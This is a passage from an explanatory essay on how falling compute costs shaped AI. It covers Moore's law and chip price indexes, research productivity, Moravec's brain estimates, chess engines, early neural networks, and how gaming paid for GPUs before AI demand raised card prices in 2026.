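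The National Research Council saw no alternative to parallel chips, but warned that most programmers still wrote software as a single sequence of steps. Neural networks suited the new chips far better than most software did, because many processors can share the work of their matrix multiplications. Graphics chips, which video-game players were already paying for, were much more parallel.

### Did prices stop falling?

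After 2004, the decline in the official US producer price index for microprocessors slowed sharply, to only 6% a year from 2009 to 2013. But *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) estimated that the prices of Intel's desktop processors, adjusted for performance, fell 42% a year over the same period.

Byrne and colleagues traced the gap to a change in how Intel set its list prices. The official index follows the price of the same chip over time, which worked while Intel kept marking down its older chips. Intel cut the price of every model launched in 2000 and 2001 within a year of launch, but by the early 2010s it did so for only about a fifth of its models. If Intel launches a better chip at the old price and leaves the older chip's price alone, the index shows no change, although buyers now get more for their money. The researchers instead estimated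 statistically how price varied with benchmark scores, and how the price of a given score changed from year to year.

A fall of 42% a year means 72% more performance per dollar each year, or tenfold growth in about 4 years. Flamm thinks this result most likely comes from leaving out chip features that affect price and production cost. Flamm's own index, which includes such features, shows a marked slowdown, and so do prices for memory chips and for chips that outside factories make to order. Byrne and colleagues argued, however, that indexes based on technical features such as clock speed miss the gains Intel made by other means once clock speeds stalled.

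A cruder calculation from Byrne and colleagues' data gives a rate in between. The performance of new Intel desktop chips, counting the gain from multiple cores, grew 60% a year in the 1990s, 41% a year from 2000 to 2004, and 29% a year from 2004 to 2013. Their list prices fell 11% a year from 2000 to 2013. Dividing 1.29 by 0.89 gives 45% more performance per dollar each year, or tenfold growth in about 6 years. Only people whose software could use all the cores got the full gain. The official index almost certainly overstated the slowdown, but estimates for ordinary processors in this period range from tenfold growth in 4 years to tenfold growth in 11.

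### A forecast that became a timetable

Moore's law held partly because the industry planned around it. A new generation of chips needs new printing equipment, materials and design software, which come from different companies and must be ready at about the same time. A shared forecast gave each supplier a date to aim for. Dennard's rules served a similar purpose. Intel's Mark Bohr wrote in *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper* (2007) that they "became a roadmap for the semiconductor industry".

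The coordination became formal in the early 1990s, when SEMATECH, a research consortium of US chipmakers, sponsored a roadmap meant to bring out new generations sooner. By the end of the decade the roadmap had become international. The time between generations fell from three years to two, and Flamm gives the roadmap much of the credit. Intel's two-year cycle was at first also a way to catch up, because its factories had fallen up to three years behind those of the leading memory-chip makers. But Intel had caught up by 1997, so catching up can't explain why it kept to roughly two years until 2014.

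The industry could not keep up the pace indefinitely by setting targets. Moving to larger wafers last reduced costs around 2002. The industry expected the next wafer size about ten years later, but it did not arrive on schedule. The last official roadmap came out in 2012 and was incomplete. After 2014, Intel took about five years to reach its next generation.

### How much research it took

If companies spend whatever it takes to meet a target, progress can look steady while its cost climbs. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how far it climbed for Moore's law. They defined

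research productivity = growth rate of transistors per chip ÷ effective number of researchers

They used a constant growth rate of 35% a year, which is a doubling every two years expressed in natural logarithms (41% a year in ordinary terms). To measure effort, they added up the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of chip equipment, then divided it by the average income of US men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is the number of skilled people the money could have hired, even though companies spent some of it on laboratories and machines. For example, $1 billion of spending counts as 10,000 researchers if such people earn $100,000.

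By this measure, research effort rose by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. Since the growth rate stayed the same, research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years.

The size of the increase depends on which kinds of company research count. In their 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues also found an 8-fold rise in effort when they counted only the share of each company's research that its patents suggest was about semiconductors, and a 26-fold rise when they used a broad measure. For Intel alone the rise was 347-fold, but Intel was three years old in 1971 and accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research, so that figure mostly reflects the growth of one company.

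In a 2021 essay, *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues first object to how Bloom and colleagues define an idea. Bloom and colleagues' formula assumes that each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold, because chips gained over a million times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971. Bloom and colleagues accept that ideas have no natural unit, and say they are really asking whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. That is the right question for compute per dollar, because it has grown exponentially.

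The essay's other main objection is that four plausible adjustments could wipe out the whole 18-fold rise:

- Counting only semiconductor research reduces it to 8-fold, as in the narrow measure.
- If half of that research concerned other products, such as solar cells and sensors, 4-fold remains.
- If the best engineers had left for software, so that the average researcher produced a quarter as many ideas, there was no rise at all.
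- If ageing companies had also made their researchers half as effective, the effort needed has actually halved.

Only the first of these adjustments rests on data about the chip industry. Guzey and colleagues present the exercise as hypothetical and think it very unlikely that the effort needed stayed constant. In a reply printed with the essay, Bloom and colleagues ask whether anyone believes that as many researchers of equal quality worked on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005. They had also argued that dividing by wages already allows for talent, because weaker researchers earn less. Guzey and colleagues answer that pay hardly reflects talent. In 1976, Steve Wozniak, soon to co-found Apple, earned $25,000 as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, while the average male graduate earned about $20,500. The exact factor is therefore uncertain, but the effort needed very likely rose several-fold.

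Transistors per chip also differ from compute per dollar, and Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that they could have used cost or performance per watt instead. The choice matters because compute per dollar did not grow steadily. For ordinary processors, a tenfold increase took 3.1 years at the 1985–1995 rate but 11 years at the 2005–2015 rate. Research effort kept rising, so by this measure research productivity fell even faster over those decades. Measured from 1975–1985, when a tenfold increase took 10.7 years, productivity fell only about as much as effort rose.

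Chip research remained worthwhile even as its productivity fell. The return to research is the growth rate of a technology divided by the growth rate of the effort put into it. Transistors per chip grew at 35% and research effort at 6.8%, a return of about 5, so each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of transistors per chip. With the narrow measure of effort, the return is about 7. The same ratio helps in estimating how much faster chips might improve if AI systems did the research.

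## What did cheaper computers do for AI before graphics chips?

From the 1970s to the mid-2000s, cheaper computers helped chess programs improve from good amateur to world champion level, but they did much less for the rest of AI. Until about 1990, most AI researchers used machines hardly faster than those of 1960. Neural networks already existed, and a few worked well on small problems, but they became widely useful only after computation became thousands of times cheaper.

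### How much computation does a brain do?

In the 1970s, Moravec, the roboticist whose data on early computers Nordhaus later used, was a doctoral student trying to make a robot see. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), he argued that AI's computers were about a million times less powerful than a human brain, and that this was a major reason for the field's disappointing progress. He wrote that researchers were spending years looking for programs that needed little computation, with no evidence that such programs existed, and compared them to people designing aircraft without a strong enough engine.

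Moravec reached the figure of a million in two ways. The first was based on the human visual system, which seemed to apply about 1,000 simple operations, such as finding edges, to each million-point image and to handle ten images a second. That makes 10,000 whole-image operations a second. The PDP-10, a standard computer in AI laboratories, needed 160 seconds for one, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec then allowed a factor of ten for programs that skip parts of the picture. The second way treated neurons as switches. If 40 billion neurons can each turn on or off 1,000 times a second, the brain can produce 40 trillion bits a second, over a million times Moravec's figure for the PDP-10.

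A later version started from the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, because researchers understand it better than the rest of the brain. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimated that the retina detects edges and movement at a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain.

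Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain is the weakest step in the estimate, because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computation per cubic centimetre as the retina. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) reports that scaling by the number of neurons had given 10¹³, and the original count of switches had given 10¹². The estimate therefore varies by a factor of at least a hundred depending on the method.

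John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and one of the founders of AI, doubted Moravec's argument. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that the ideas of the time might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power, and that existing computers might be enough if someone programmed them well enough. He also proposed a test based on Moravec's estimate that a PDP-10 could do everything the visual system does to one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about two days. If power were all that was missing, someone should have been able to demonstrate human-level vision at that speed.

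This is a good objection to the idea that researchers already had the right programs. It is weaker against Moravec's other claim, that faster computers would help researchers find the right programs by letting them test competing schemes, because someone who waits two days for each picture can't test many schemes. McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase.

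Moravec first forecast that the cost of computing would fall a thousandfold in ten years, which would have put a brain's worth of computation within a million-dollar budget by 1986. This was far too optimistic, since by Nordhaus's rates compute per dollar grew less than tenfold over that decade. Moravec's 1998 forecast, that home computers would reach 10¹⁴ instructions a second before 2030, has been much more accurate. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card does about 0.8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, although arithmetic on a graphics chip is not the same as general-purpose instructions.

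But the brain estimate covers only running a finished program. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, the main training phase of Reflection's Beam model would take about a thousand years. Moravec did expect training to happen on central computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those in robots, which would cut the time to about a year.

### Thirty years at one MIPS

AI researchers gained little speed from falling prices at first. According to Moravec, the computers available to individual AI programs stayed near 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) from 1960 to 1990, while computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful. Funding shrank and the number of research groups grew, so researchers used cheaper machines rather than faster ones. In the 1960s they used computers that cost millions of dollars. By the mid-1980s, a $10,000 personal workstation was about as fast.

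From 1990, the computing power available to AI programs doubled every year, reaching 500 million instructions per second (MIPS) by 1998. Programs that could read print in unfamiliar typefaces or transcribe continuous speech appeared in the same decade. These programs relied more on learning from examples because they had too many adjustable values for a programmer to set by hand.

Data on individual systems fit this account less well. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found that the training compute of milestone systems doubled about every 21 months from 1952 to 2010. At that rate it would have grown 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, as fast as the power of computers in general. Both accounts could be true, because milestone systems are not typical and training compute also rises when researchers run a program for longer. But the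 trend is based on just 19 systems over 58 years, so it is weak evidence about the computing power available to ordinary AI researchers.

### Why faster computers play better chess

Chess escaped the freeze because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity. It is also the easiest case to measure because players have Elo ratings. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the points in their games. According to Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, a master needs a rating of 2,200 and a grandmaster needs 2,500, while the highest human rating ever is 2,882.

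A chess program tries its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own next moves and so on, and scores the positions it reaches. It then chooses the move that leads to the best score if both sides play well. A typical position offers 30 to 40 moves, so looking one move further ahead could multiply the work by that much. Alpha-beta search avoids most of this work by skipping the remaining replies to a move once one reply makes that move worse than an alternative already examined. At best, this reduces the multiplier to about its square root, or roughly 6.

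A computer that is six times as fast can therefore search about one level deeper in the same time. In the 1970s, Ken Thompson of Bell Labs measured how much each level helped by making versions of the chess program Belle play each other at different depths. As Grace (2013) recounts in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, each level added about 200 points between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, and less above that. Since a sixfold speed-up is about 2.6 doublings, each doubling added roughly 77 points in that range.

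The best-known machines of the period searched at very different speeds:

| Machine | Year | Positions per second | Approximate rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess 4.7 | 1978 | A few thousand | 2,000 |
| Belle | 1983 | 160,000 | 2,250 |
| Deep Thought | 1989 | 700,000 | 2,550 |
| Deep Blue | 1997 | 200 million | 2,800 |

Over these 19 years, ratings rose by about 50 points per doubling of speed, a figure that includes any gains from better software. Deep Blue's rating is the least certain, because it rests mainly on a six-game match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* points out that winning a match doesn't prove the winner has the higher rating. The top machine's rating passed the top human's in 2006.

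Cheaper general-purpose computers account for only part of these speeds. Chess 4.7 ran on an ordinary mainframe, but the other three used circuits designed for chess. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions to examine a position, so by Moravec's calculation it would have needed 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue's speed. IBM also spent heavily on Deep Blue. The cost of chess hardware peaked with that machine and then fell, because later programs could beat any human on much cheaper computers.

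### How much of the gain came from hardware?

Grace found that chess programs had improved by around 50 rating points a year for four decades, and that the evidence, though very noisy, was consistent with hardware accounting for about half of that gain. When a Swedish rating organisation moved to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores in 2008, the average program gained 120 points. Software was improving too, since two versions of the program Rybka differed by about 200 points on equivalent hardware.

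*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) attributes more of the improvement in chess programs to hardware. It compares the ratings of programs since 1957 with the number of positions they searched per second. A tenfold increase in speed was associated with a gain of 242 points, or about 73 per doubling, and differences in speed accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings.

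However, software was improving over the same years, so some of the gains attributed to speed may have come from better programs. A better-written program also searches more positions per second on the same chip, so that measure of speed partly reflects software. When Thompson and colleagues compared the changes from one program to the next, the gain per tenfold increase in speed fell to 93 points, and speed explained only 3% of the variation. In their data, speed grew 38% a year and ratings rose 37.6 points a year. Speed would account for about 34 of those points by the first method and 13 by the second. The second method probably understates the effect, since programmers may need years to make full use of a faster machine.

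Running old programs on new computers is more informative. Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, did this with Rebel 6, a program rated 2,415 on a 1990s Pentium PC. On a modern machine, with about 200 times as much computation per move, Rebel played 1,911 games against the 2021 program Stockfish 13, drawing 18 and losing the rest. Hippke estimated from these games that Rebel's rating had risen to 2,689, compared with 3,630 for Stockfish on the same machine. New hardware therefore accounted for 274 points, or 23%, of the 1,215-point gap between Rebel on the Pentium and Stockfish on the modern machine. From 2013 to 2021, hardware explained about half of the gain.

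Rebel gained only about 36 points per doubling, half of what the statistical study would suggest. Hippke attributed the difference to diminishing returns. In the discussion below Christiano's *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), he estimated that a doubling adds around 300 points on a very slow computer but only about 30 after ten further doublings.

The split between hardware and software also depends on which is upgraded first. According to Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a modern version of Stockfish plays at Kasparov's level on a 486 PC from 1994, a machine a little slower than Rebel's Pentium. Kasparov's peak rating was 2,851. Starting from Rebel on its old PC, better software alone therefore adds at least 435 points, and the modern computer adds the remaining 780. In this order, hardware accounts for about 64% of the improvement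 instead of 23%. The calculation is rough because it mixes rating lists and versions of Stockfish, but this mixing can't explain so large a difference. Stockfish makes much better use of a fast computer than Rebel does, so part of the improvement required both the new program and the new machine.

Christiano proposed treating this adaptation of software to bigger computers as a separate source of progress. Its effect may be small over short periods. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13 on a modern computer, and Stockfish 13 could match the older version's normal play with about a thirtieth of the computation. The newer program's advantage was therefore about the same when it had less computation, whereas it should have shrunk if the program had mainly adapted to faster machines. However, Hippke tested the low-computation case with only ten games.

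### Neural networks that had to wait

Researchers developed several of the methods behind today's neural networks decades before they came into wide use. According to Schmidhuber's *Deep Learning* (2019), backpropagation, the backward pass used in training, dates from 1970. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used it to train a network that read handwritten digits from US postcodes. The LSTM, a network that processes words or sounds in sequence and can remember earlier ones, followed in the 1990s.

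LeCun's network learned from 7,291 images, each 16 pixels square. Training took three days on a workstation, and the network misread 5% of the digits in a test. Andrej Karpathy rebuilt it in 2022 and described the results in *Deep Neural Nets: 33 Years Ago and 33 Years from Now*. A laptop trained the network in about 90 seconds, some 3,000 times as fast, with similar accuracy. Karpathy then added techniques that researchers had developed since 1989, such as slightly shifting the training images and randomly switching off parts of the network during training. These cut errors by about 60% using the same images, and reading a digit took no extra computation. Training on more images reduced errors further.

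Missing techniques therefore explain much of the gap on this small task. A 1989 workstation could have used most of them, but slow computers made them harder to discover. Each training run took three days, so the workstation could train the network only about 120 times a year. Karpathy's laptop could complete that many runs in three hours.

Limited data and limited compute together held neural networks back. LeCun's workstation would have taken more than a year to make the same number of passes through a million images, even images that small. A huge collection of labelled photographs would have been of little use in 1989, so there was little reason to pay people to make one.

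The LSTM is a clearer case of a missing technique. In the 1980s, backpropagation did not work well in networks with many layers. The error signal changes in size at every step backwards, and if each step halves it, only about a millionth is left after 20 steps. The early layers then learn almost nothing, and a faster computer doesn't solve this. Sepp Hochreiter, a student of Schmidhuber's, analysed the problem in 1991, and the two designed the LSTM to carry the signal back without shrinking it.

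The LSTM took almost 20 years to reach wide use. Its main paper came out in 1997, it won handwriting competitions in 2009, and Google used it for speech recognition in 2015 and for translation by 2017. Schmidhuber, one of its inventors, writes that computation first had to become 1,000 times cheaper. An inventor has reason to favor an explanation in which the original idea needed no improvement, and the same history lists important later additions, including a way for the network to forget (1999–2000) and a training method for unsegmented speech (2006). But price did matter a great deal. Based on the growth rates measured for CPUs and then GPUs, a training run that cost $100,000 in 2016 would have cost roughly $400 million in 1997.

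### The Bitter Lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton concluded from this history that researchers repeatedly try to build human knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and general methods that can use ever more computation, namely search and learning, overtake these programs. In chess, deep search beat programs designed to reason as human players do. In speech recognition and vision, learning from data beat rules written by experts. Sutton attributed this pattern to the falling cost of computation. Researchers plan as if they will always have about the same amount, but soon after a typical project ends, they have far more.

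The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days, in *A Better Lesson*, that human ingenuity still played a part, since people chose the design of each network and collected the data. The convolutional networks used for images, for example, are built on the human insight that an object looks the same wherever it appears in the picture. LeCun's digit reader already used this idea. Shimon Whiteson, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, objected similarly that AI has advanced by finding the right knowledge to build in, and that failed attempts show only that some of the knowledge built in was wrong.

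The history of computer chess supports parts of both views. Deep Blue won largely through speed, but grandmasters helped tune how it scored positions, and over some later periods better software improved chess programs at least as much as faster hardware did. Many of those software gains came from better search, which is the kind of progress Sutton recommends. Regan notes that designers have also replaced human judgement with massive automated testing to set the scoring weights.

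Evidence from other fields shows that computation matters, but it doesn't show that expert knowledge is unimportant. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power improved three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree, and that computing power accounted for 94% of the variation in the forecasts' accuracy. The forecasting programs solved equations that physicists had worked out, so more computation made that knowledge more useful.

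Brooks also objected that Moore's law was slowing, which matters because Sutton's advice depends on how quickly computation gets cheaper. From 1995 to 2006, compute per dollar grew at a rate of about sixfold every three years, so a method that was too expensive at the start of a three-year research project could be practical by the end. From 2005 to 2015, compute per dollar for ordinary processors less than doubled every three years.

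## How did video games pay for the graphics processor?

Video-game players bought graphics chips by the million, which spread the cost of designing each chip over so many sales that manufacturers could bring out a new one almost every year. To give players smoother and more realistic pictures, chipmakers built processors that did the same short calculation on many numbers at once. By 2006 these could also run programs unrelated to games, so when ordinary processors stopped getting much faster around 2005, a cheap parallel alternative was already on sale. AI has since become by far the larger market for these chips, which has raised prices for gamers.

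### Why game images suit a parallel chip

A 3D game describes every object as a mesh of triangles. For each frame, the computer works out where the corners of the triangles fall on the screen. It multiplies the four numbers that describe a corner by a four-by-four table of numbers, which takes 16 multiplications and 12 additions, and then divides by distance so that faraway objects look smaller. Next it finds the pixels that each triangle covers. For each pixel, it looks up a colour in a picture of the object's surface, called a texture, adjusts the colour for the lighting and checks whether a nearer object hides that point.

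Each calculation is short, but there are a great many of them. A modern 4K screen has 8.3 million pixels. At 60 frames a second, the computer has to colour about 500 million pixels every second, and if each pixel takes 1,000 operations, it has to do 500 billion operations a second. A processor that did 3 billion operations a second, one after another, could do only six for each pixel.

A GPU can calculate most pixels in any order, because one pixel's colour rarely depends on its neighbour's. The calculations also use the same instructions, so a single control circuit can direct many arithmetic circuits. RedShark News' *How the GPU took over the world* compares a GPU to a row of a thousand calculators with one lever that presses all the "equals" buttons at once.

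It also doesn't matter how long any one pixel takes, as long as the whole frame is ready in a sixtieth of a second. Designers of ordinary processors use much of the chip to run a single sequence of steps quickly, but graphics chip designers could fill that space with more arithmetic circuits. The matrix multiplications in a neural network suit graphics chips for the same reasons.

### From fixed effects to general programs

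At first, only professionals could afford hardware for 3D graphics. From 1968, Evans and Sutherland built multi-rack machines for uses such as flight simulation, and in the late 1980s Silicon Graphics sold 3D workstations. The mass market began with game consoles such as Sony's PlayStation, according to *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)* (Dally, Keckler and Kirk, 2021). PC gamers wanted 3D too, and more than 60 companies started up to supply them. One was Nvidia, which Jensen Huang and two partners founded in 1993.

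3dfx, which started a year later, had the first big success on the PC with its Voodoo cards. A Voodoo card took over colouring pixels from the PC's main processor, which still placed the corners of the triangles. Bilotta, Rustico and Hérault's *General-purpose programming on GPU* gives the example of *Tomb Raider*, which ran at 15 frames a second without the card and 30 with it. The chip could do only a fixed set of drawing steps, so it was no use for other work, but its sales showed that players would pay for a second processor.

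Developers had to write their games for the Voodoo using 3dfx's own software interface. Microsoft's Direct3D replaced such interfaces with a standard one that worked with cards from any manufacturer. Players could then switch brands without losing their games, which forced manufacturers to compete on speed and effects. 3dfx failed in late 2000, and Nvidia bought much of its technology.

Developers also wanted more detailed shapes, but with every extra triangle the main processor had to calculate the positions of more corners. Nvidia's GeForce 256, released in 1999, moved this work onto the graphics chip, along with the lighting calculations. Nvidia called it a "graphics processing unit", a name still used for such chips. The chip could do floating-point matrix arithmetic at high speed, although developers could change only the settings, not the sequence of steps.

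Before long, games looked alike because they all used the same built-in effects. People making computer-generated images that did not have to be drawn instantly had avoided this since the 1980s by writing short programs, called shaders, to calculate how each surface looked. The GeForce 3 (2001) let game developers write shaders for the corners of triangles, and Dally and his co-authors date programmable pixel shaders to the GeForce FX of 2002. SIGGRAPH's *The Eras of GPU Development* (2025) dates both kinds of shader to the end of 2000, when Microsoft included them in DirectX 8, but the first pixel shaders could be only a few instructions long. Shaders let a graphics chip run game developers' own programs on many pieces of data at once.

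Longer shaders needed more precise numbers. Graphics chips had typically stored each pixel's red, green and blue as whole numbers from 0 to 255. That range is too narrow for a scene with both bright sunlight and deep shadow, and rounding errors build up over many steps. In December 2002, Microsoft's Direct3D 9 added textures made of floating-point numbers. A chip could now save precise results and read them back for another round of calculation, as scientific programs often need to do. The GeForce 6 of 2004 had a peak speed of 108 billion FLOP/s, compared with 8 billion for a main processor of the time. Scientists began to use such chips, although they had to express their calculations as drawings of triangles.

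Graphics chips still had separate circuits for corners and for pixels, which was inefficient. A scene full of tiny triangles overloaded the corner circuits while the pixel circuits sat idle, and a large blank wall did the reverse. In November 2006, Direct3D 10 added another type of shader, which created new shapes on the chip. Nvidia's GeForce 8800, launched the same month, ran every type of shader on one pool of identical processors. Its peak speed was 346 billion FLOP/s, more than three times that of the GeForce 6. The processors could also run programs unrelated to graphics, and Nvidia launched CUDA, a programming system for writing them.

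### Why millions of players made the chips cheap

Designing a chip costs the same whether the company goes on to sell a thousand or ten million. Suppose that a design costs $200 million and each chip then costs $50 to make. (These figures are invented to show the arithmetic.)

| Buyers | Chips sold | Design cost per chip | Total cost per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamers, one year | 10 million | $20 | $70 |
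| Scientists, one year | 20,000 | $10,000 | $10,050 |
| Scientists, five years | 100,000 | $2,000 | $2,050 |

If gamers pay $100 per chip, the company has $300 million left after covering its costs, more than enough to pay for next year's design. Scientists can buy the same chip for $100. A chip made only for scientists would have to be about 100 times as fast to offer the same compute per dollar.

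Keeping the scientific chip on sale for five years cuts its cost to $2,050, but the chip goes out of date in that time. At the rate Nordhaus measured for 1995–2006, compute per dollar for ordinary computers grew about twentyfold every five years. In practice, a company with so few customers would probably design a simpler, cheaper chip. A price of thousands of dollars would also drive away some of those customers.

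Real sales were at least as large as the example assumes. Sony sold just over 100 million of its first PlayStation. Jon Peddie's market report *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (2026) puts sales of PC graphics cards at 44.8 million in 2025, though not all of them went to gamers. Nvidia used its income to keep redesigning its chips, and released at least eight designs between 1997 and 2006.

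Games remained Nvidia's main business well after AI researchers had adopted its chips. In the year to January 2016, gaming brought in $2.8 billion of the company's $5.0 billion in revenue, or 56%, and data centres only $0.3 billion. Gaming was still ahead in the year to January 2022, with $12.5 billion against $10.6 billion for data centres. A year later, data centres brought in $15.0 billion and gaming $9.1 billion.

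### Would AI have got its chips without games?

Companies built parallel machines long before GPUs, but those machines had no mass market. The Cray-1 of 1976 was a vector supercomputer, so one instruction could process a whole list of numbers. It cost about $8 million, and Cray sold roughly 80. The Connection Machine of the mid-1980s was even closer to a modern GPU, with up to 65,536 simple processors working at once. Its inventor, Danny Hillis, intended it for AI. It cost millions of dollars and sold mainly to government laboratories and universities. Its maker, Thinking Machines, went bankrupt in 1994.

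These machines also came at a bad time, so their failure does not prove that parallel chips needed games to succeed. From the mid-1980s, ordinary computers improved so quickly that a specialised machine offering ten times the value of a PC would have lost its lead within about four years. After 2005, it would have kept that lead for about 11 years. Even without games, investing in a specialised machine made far more sense in 2010 than in 1990.

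Some of the ideas in the GPU came from outside games. At Stanford, William Dally led research on "stream processors", parallel chips for general calculation. He began advising Nvidia in 2003, and the research influenced the design of the GeForce 8. Ian Buck, the main developer of a programming language for one of the Stanford designs, joined Nvidia in 2004 and helped create CUDA. Researchers could therefore work out how to build such chips without the games market, but sales to gamers paid for putting them into millions of PCs.

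Companies have since paid to develop chips for AI without relying on sales to gamers. Google, for example, began using its first TPU in 2015, about 15 months after starting the design. By then, Google knew that neural networks were useful, partly because researchers had been training them on gaming chips. Without those chips, Google might have taken longer to learn this.

Supposing that researchers had only ordinary processors gives a rough upper limit on the delay. In 2004, the GeForce 6 had 13.5 times the peak speed of an ordinary processor. If the two cost about the same, ordinary processors improving at their post-2005 pace would have taken about 12 years to match it.

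But a rich company could have bought more processors instead of waiting. According to Dally and colleagues, Google Brain researchers did this in 2010, using 16,000 ordinary processors to train a network that found cats in internet images. Two years later, a repeat of the experiment needed only 48 GPUs. Google might therefore have discovered the value of large networks anyway and then designed chips for them. Phone cameras might also have created another mass market, since they have to do the same calculations on millions of pixels.

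Games still allowed more people to take part in the research. In 2012, a university group transformed image recognition with a network it trained on two gaming cards in two weeks. If only companies with thousands of processors could have run such experiments, far fewer people would have been trying out ideas. Progress would most likely have been delayed by several years rather than a decade or more, though this is a judgement that can't be tested.

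### AI becomes the main customer

Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of that, or 93%, and everything else the company sells brought in $8.2 billion.

Nvidia no longer reports gaming revenue separately. In its results for the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia (2026) introduced a category called Edge Computing, which covers PCs and game consoles but also workstations, robots, cars and equipment for mobile-phone networks. Our World in Data's *NVIDIA's quarterly revenue by market segment* (2026) compared eight quarters reported both ways and confirmed that the new category equals the old gaming, professional graphics, car and "other" categories combined.

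A year earlier, Nvidia still reported gaming revenue separately. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX and RTX AI PC revenue hits $4.3 billion*, gaming brought in $4.3 billion in the quarter to October 2025. That was 7.5% of Nvidia's revenue and about three-quarters of its revenue outside data centres. If gaming still makes up three-quarters of non-data-centre revenue, it now brings in about $6 billion a quarter, or 5% of Nvidia's total.

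Gaming sales are now too small to pay for Nvidia's chip designs. In the quarter to April 2026, the company spent $6.3 billion on research and development, while its entire Edge Computing category, which includes gaming, brought in $6.4 billion. Sales of gaming cards would not have covered the research and development even if the cards had cost nothing to make.

Some of that research does benefit gamers. *What Started as a Pixel Pusher Became the Heart of AI* (Peddie, 2025) describes how gaming cards now include tensor cores, the circuits for matrix arithmetic that Nvidia introduced for AI. Games use them to predict the missing pixels in a frame drawn at low resolution, or to generate whole frames between the drawn ones. Players get a smoother picture without the card calculating every pixel in full.

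But gamers now compete with AI companies for parts. Data centres have taken a growing share of the world's memory chips, which has raised the cost of gaming cards. At first, buyers rushed to beat the price rises. Lilly (2026), in *Desktop GPU Shipments Surge To 4-Year High*, reports that manufacturers shipped 12.5 million graphics cards in the second quarter of 2026, the most since early 2022.

Shipments then fell 9.9% in the third quarter, to 11.2 million, whereas over the previous ten years they had risen by an average of 13.6% in that quarter (Peddie, 2026, *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise*). Peddie blames the fall mainly on memory and component costs, but also on the earlier rush, because people who had just bought a card did not need another. Data-centre board shipments rose 29% in the same quarter. Peddie expects graphics card sales to fall to 33.6 million in 2028, a quarter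 below the 2025 level.

Graphics card prices rose 35% in the three months to early November 2026, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which tracks the cheapest in-stock card of each model in ten countries. By then, cards cost on average 44% more than at launch, according to UNIAN's *Геймери залишаться без ПК*, which reports on the same survey.

The most expensive cards rose most in price. Nvidia's RTX 5090 launched at $1,999 in January 2025, and by October 2026 the cheapest one in the United States cost $9,400. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* reports that in mid-November Newegg had it back in stock from $6,599. By the end of the month, German prices had also begun to fall for the RTX 5090 and some other Nvidia cards, though Hardwareluxx's *GeForce RTX 5090* found no fall for cards from Nvidia's rival AMD.

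Nvidia may also be making fewer gaming chips. UA.News' *Nvidia will cut production of graphics processors for gaming graphics cards* repeats a claim from a Chinese industry forum that Nvidia will supply card makers with 20–30% fewer gaming chips from November 2026 to January 2027. Nvidia has not commented. The same report mentions a cut of 30–40% in the first half of 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the four-year high in card shipments that spring, unless manufacturers were using up stocks or the cut applied only to some countries.

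Compute per dollar has fallen for anyone who buys gaming cards to train neural networks. At $6,599, an RTX 5090 offers about 70% less computation per dollar than it did at its launch price of $1,999.

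## How did neural networks come to be trained on graphics processors?

By 2004, researchers were training neural networks on gaming cards by writing the arithmetic as graphics operations. Few people could do this, and some of the early gains were small. From 2007, Nvidia's CUDA let anyone who knew the programming language C write programs for the cards. In published tests, the cards then trained networks 10 to 70 times as fast as ordinary processors. In 2012, a university team used two cards costing about $500 each to train a network that beat every rival method in a major image-recognition contest.

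### Multiplication disguised as drawing

Around 2000, Ian Buck and a small group at Stanford began testing what game graphics chips could do besides graphics. Buck told The Next Platform that the group saw that matrix multiplication fitted the same pattern as shaders, which repeat a few instructions for every pixel.

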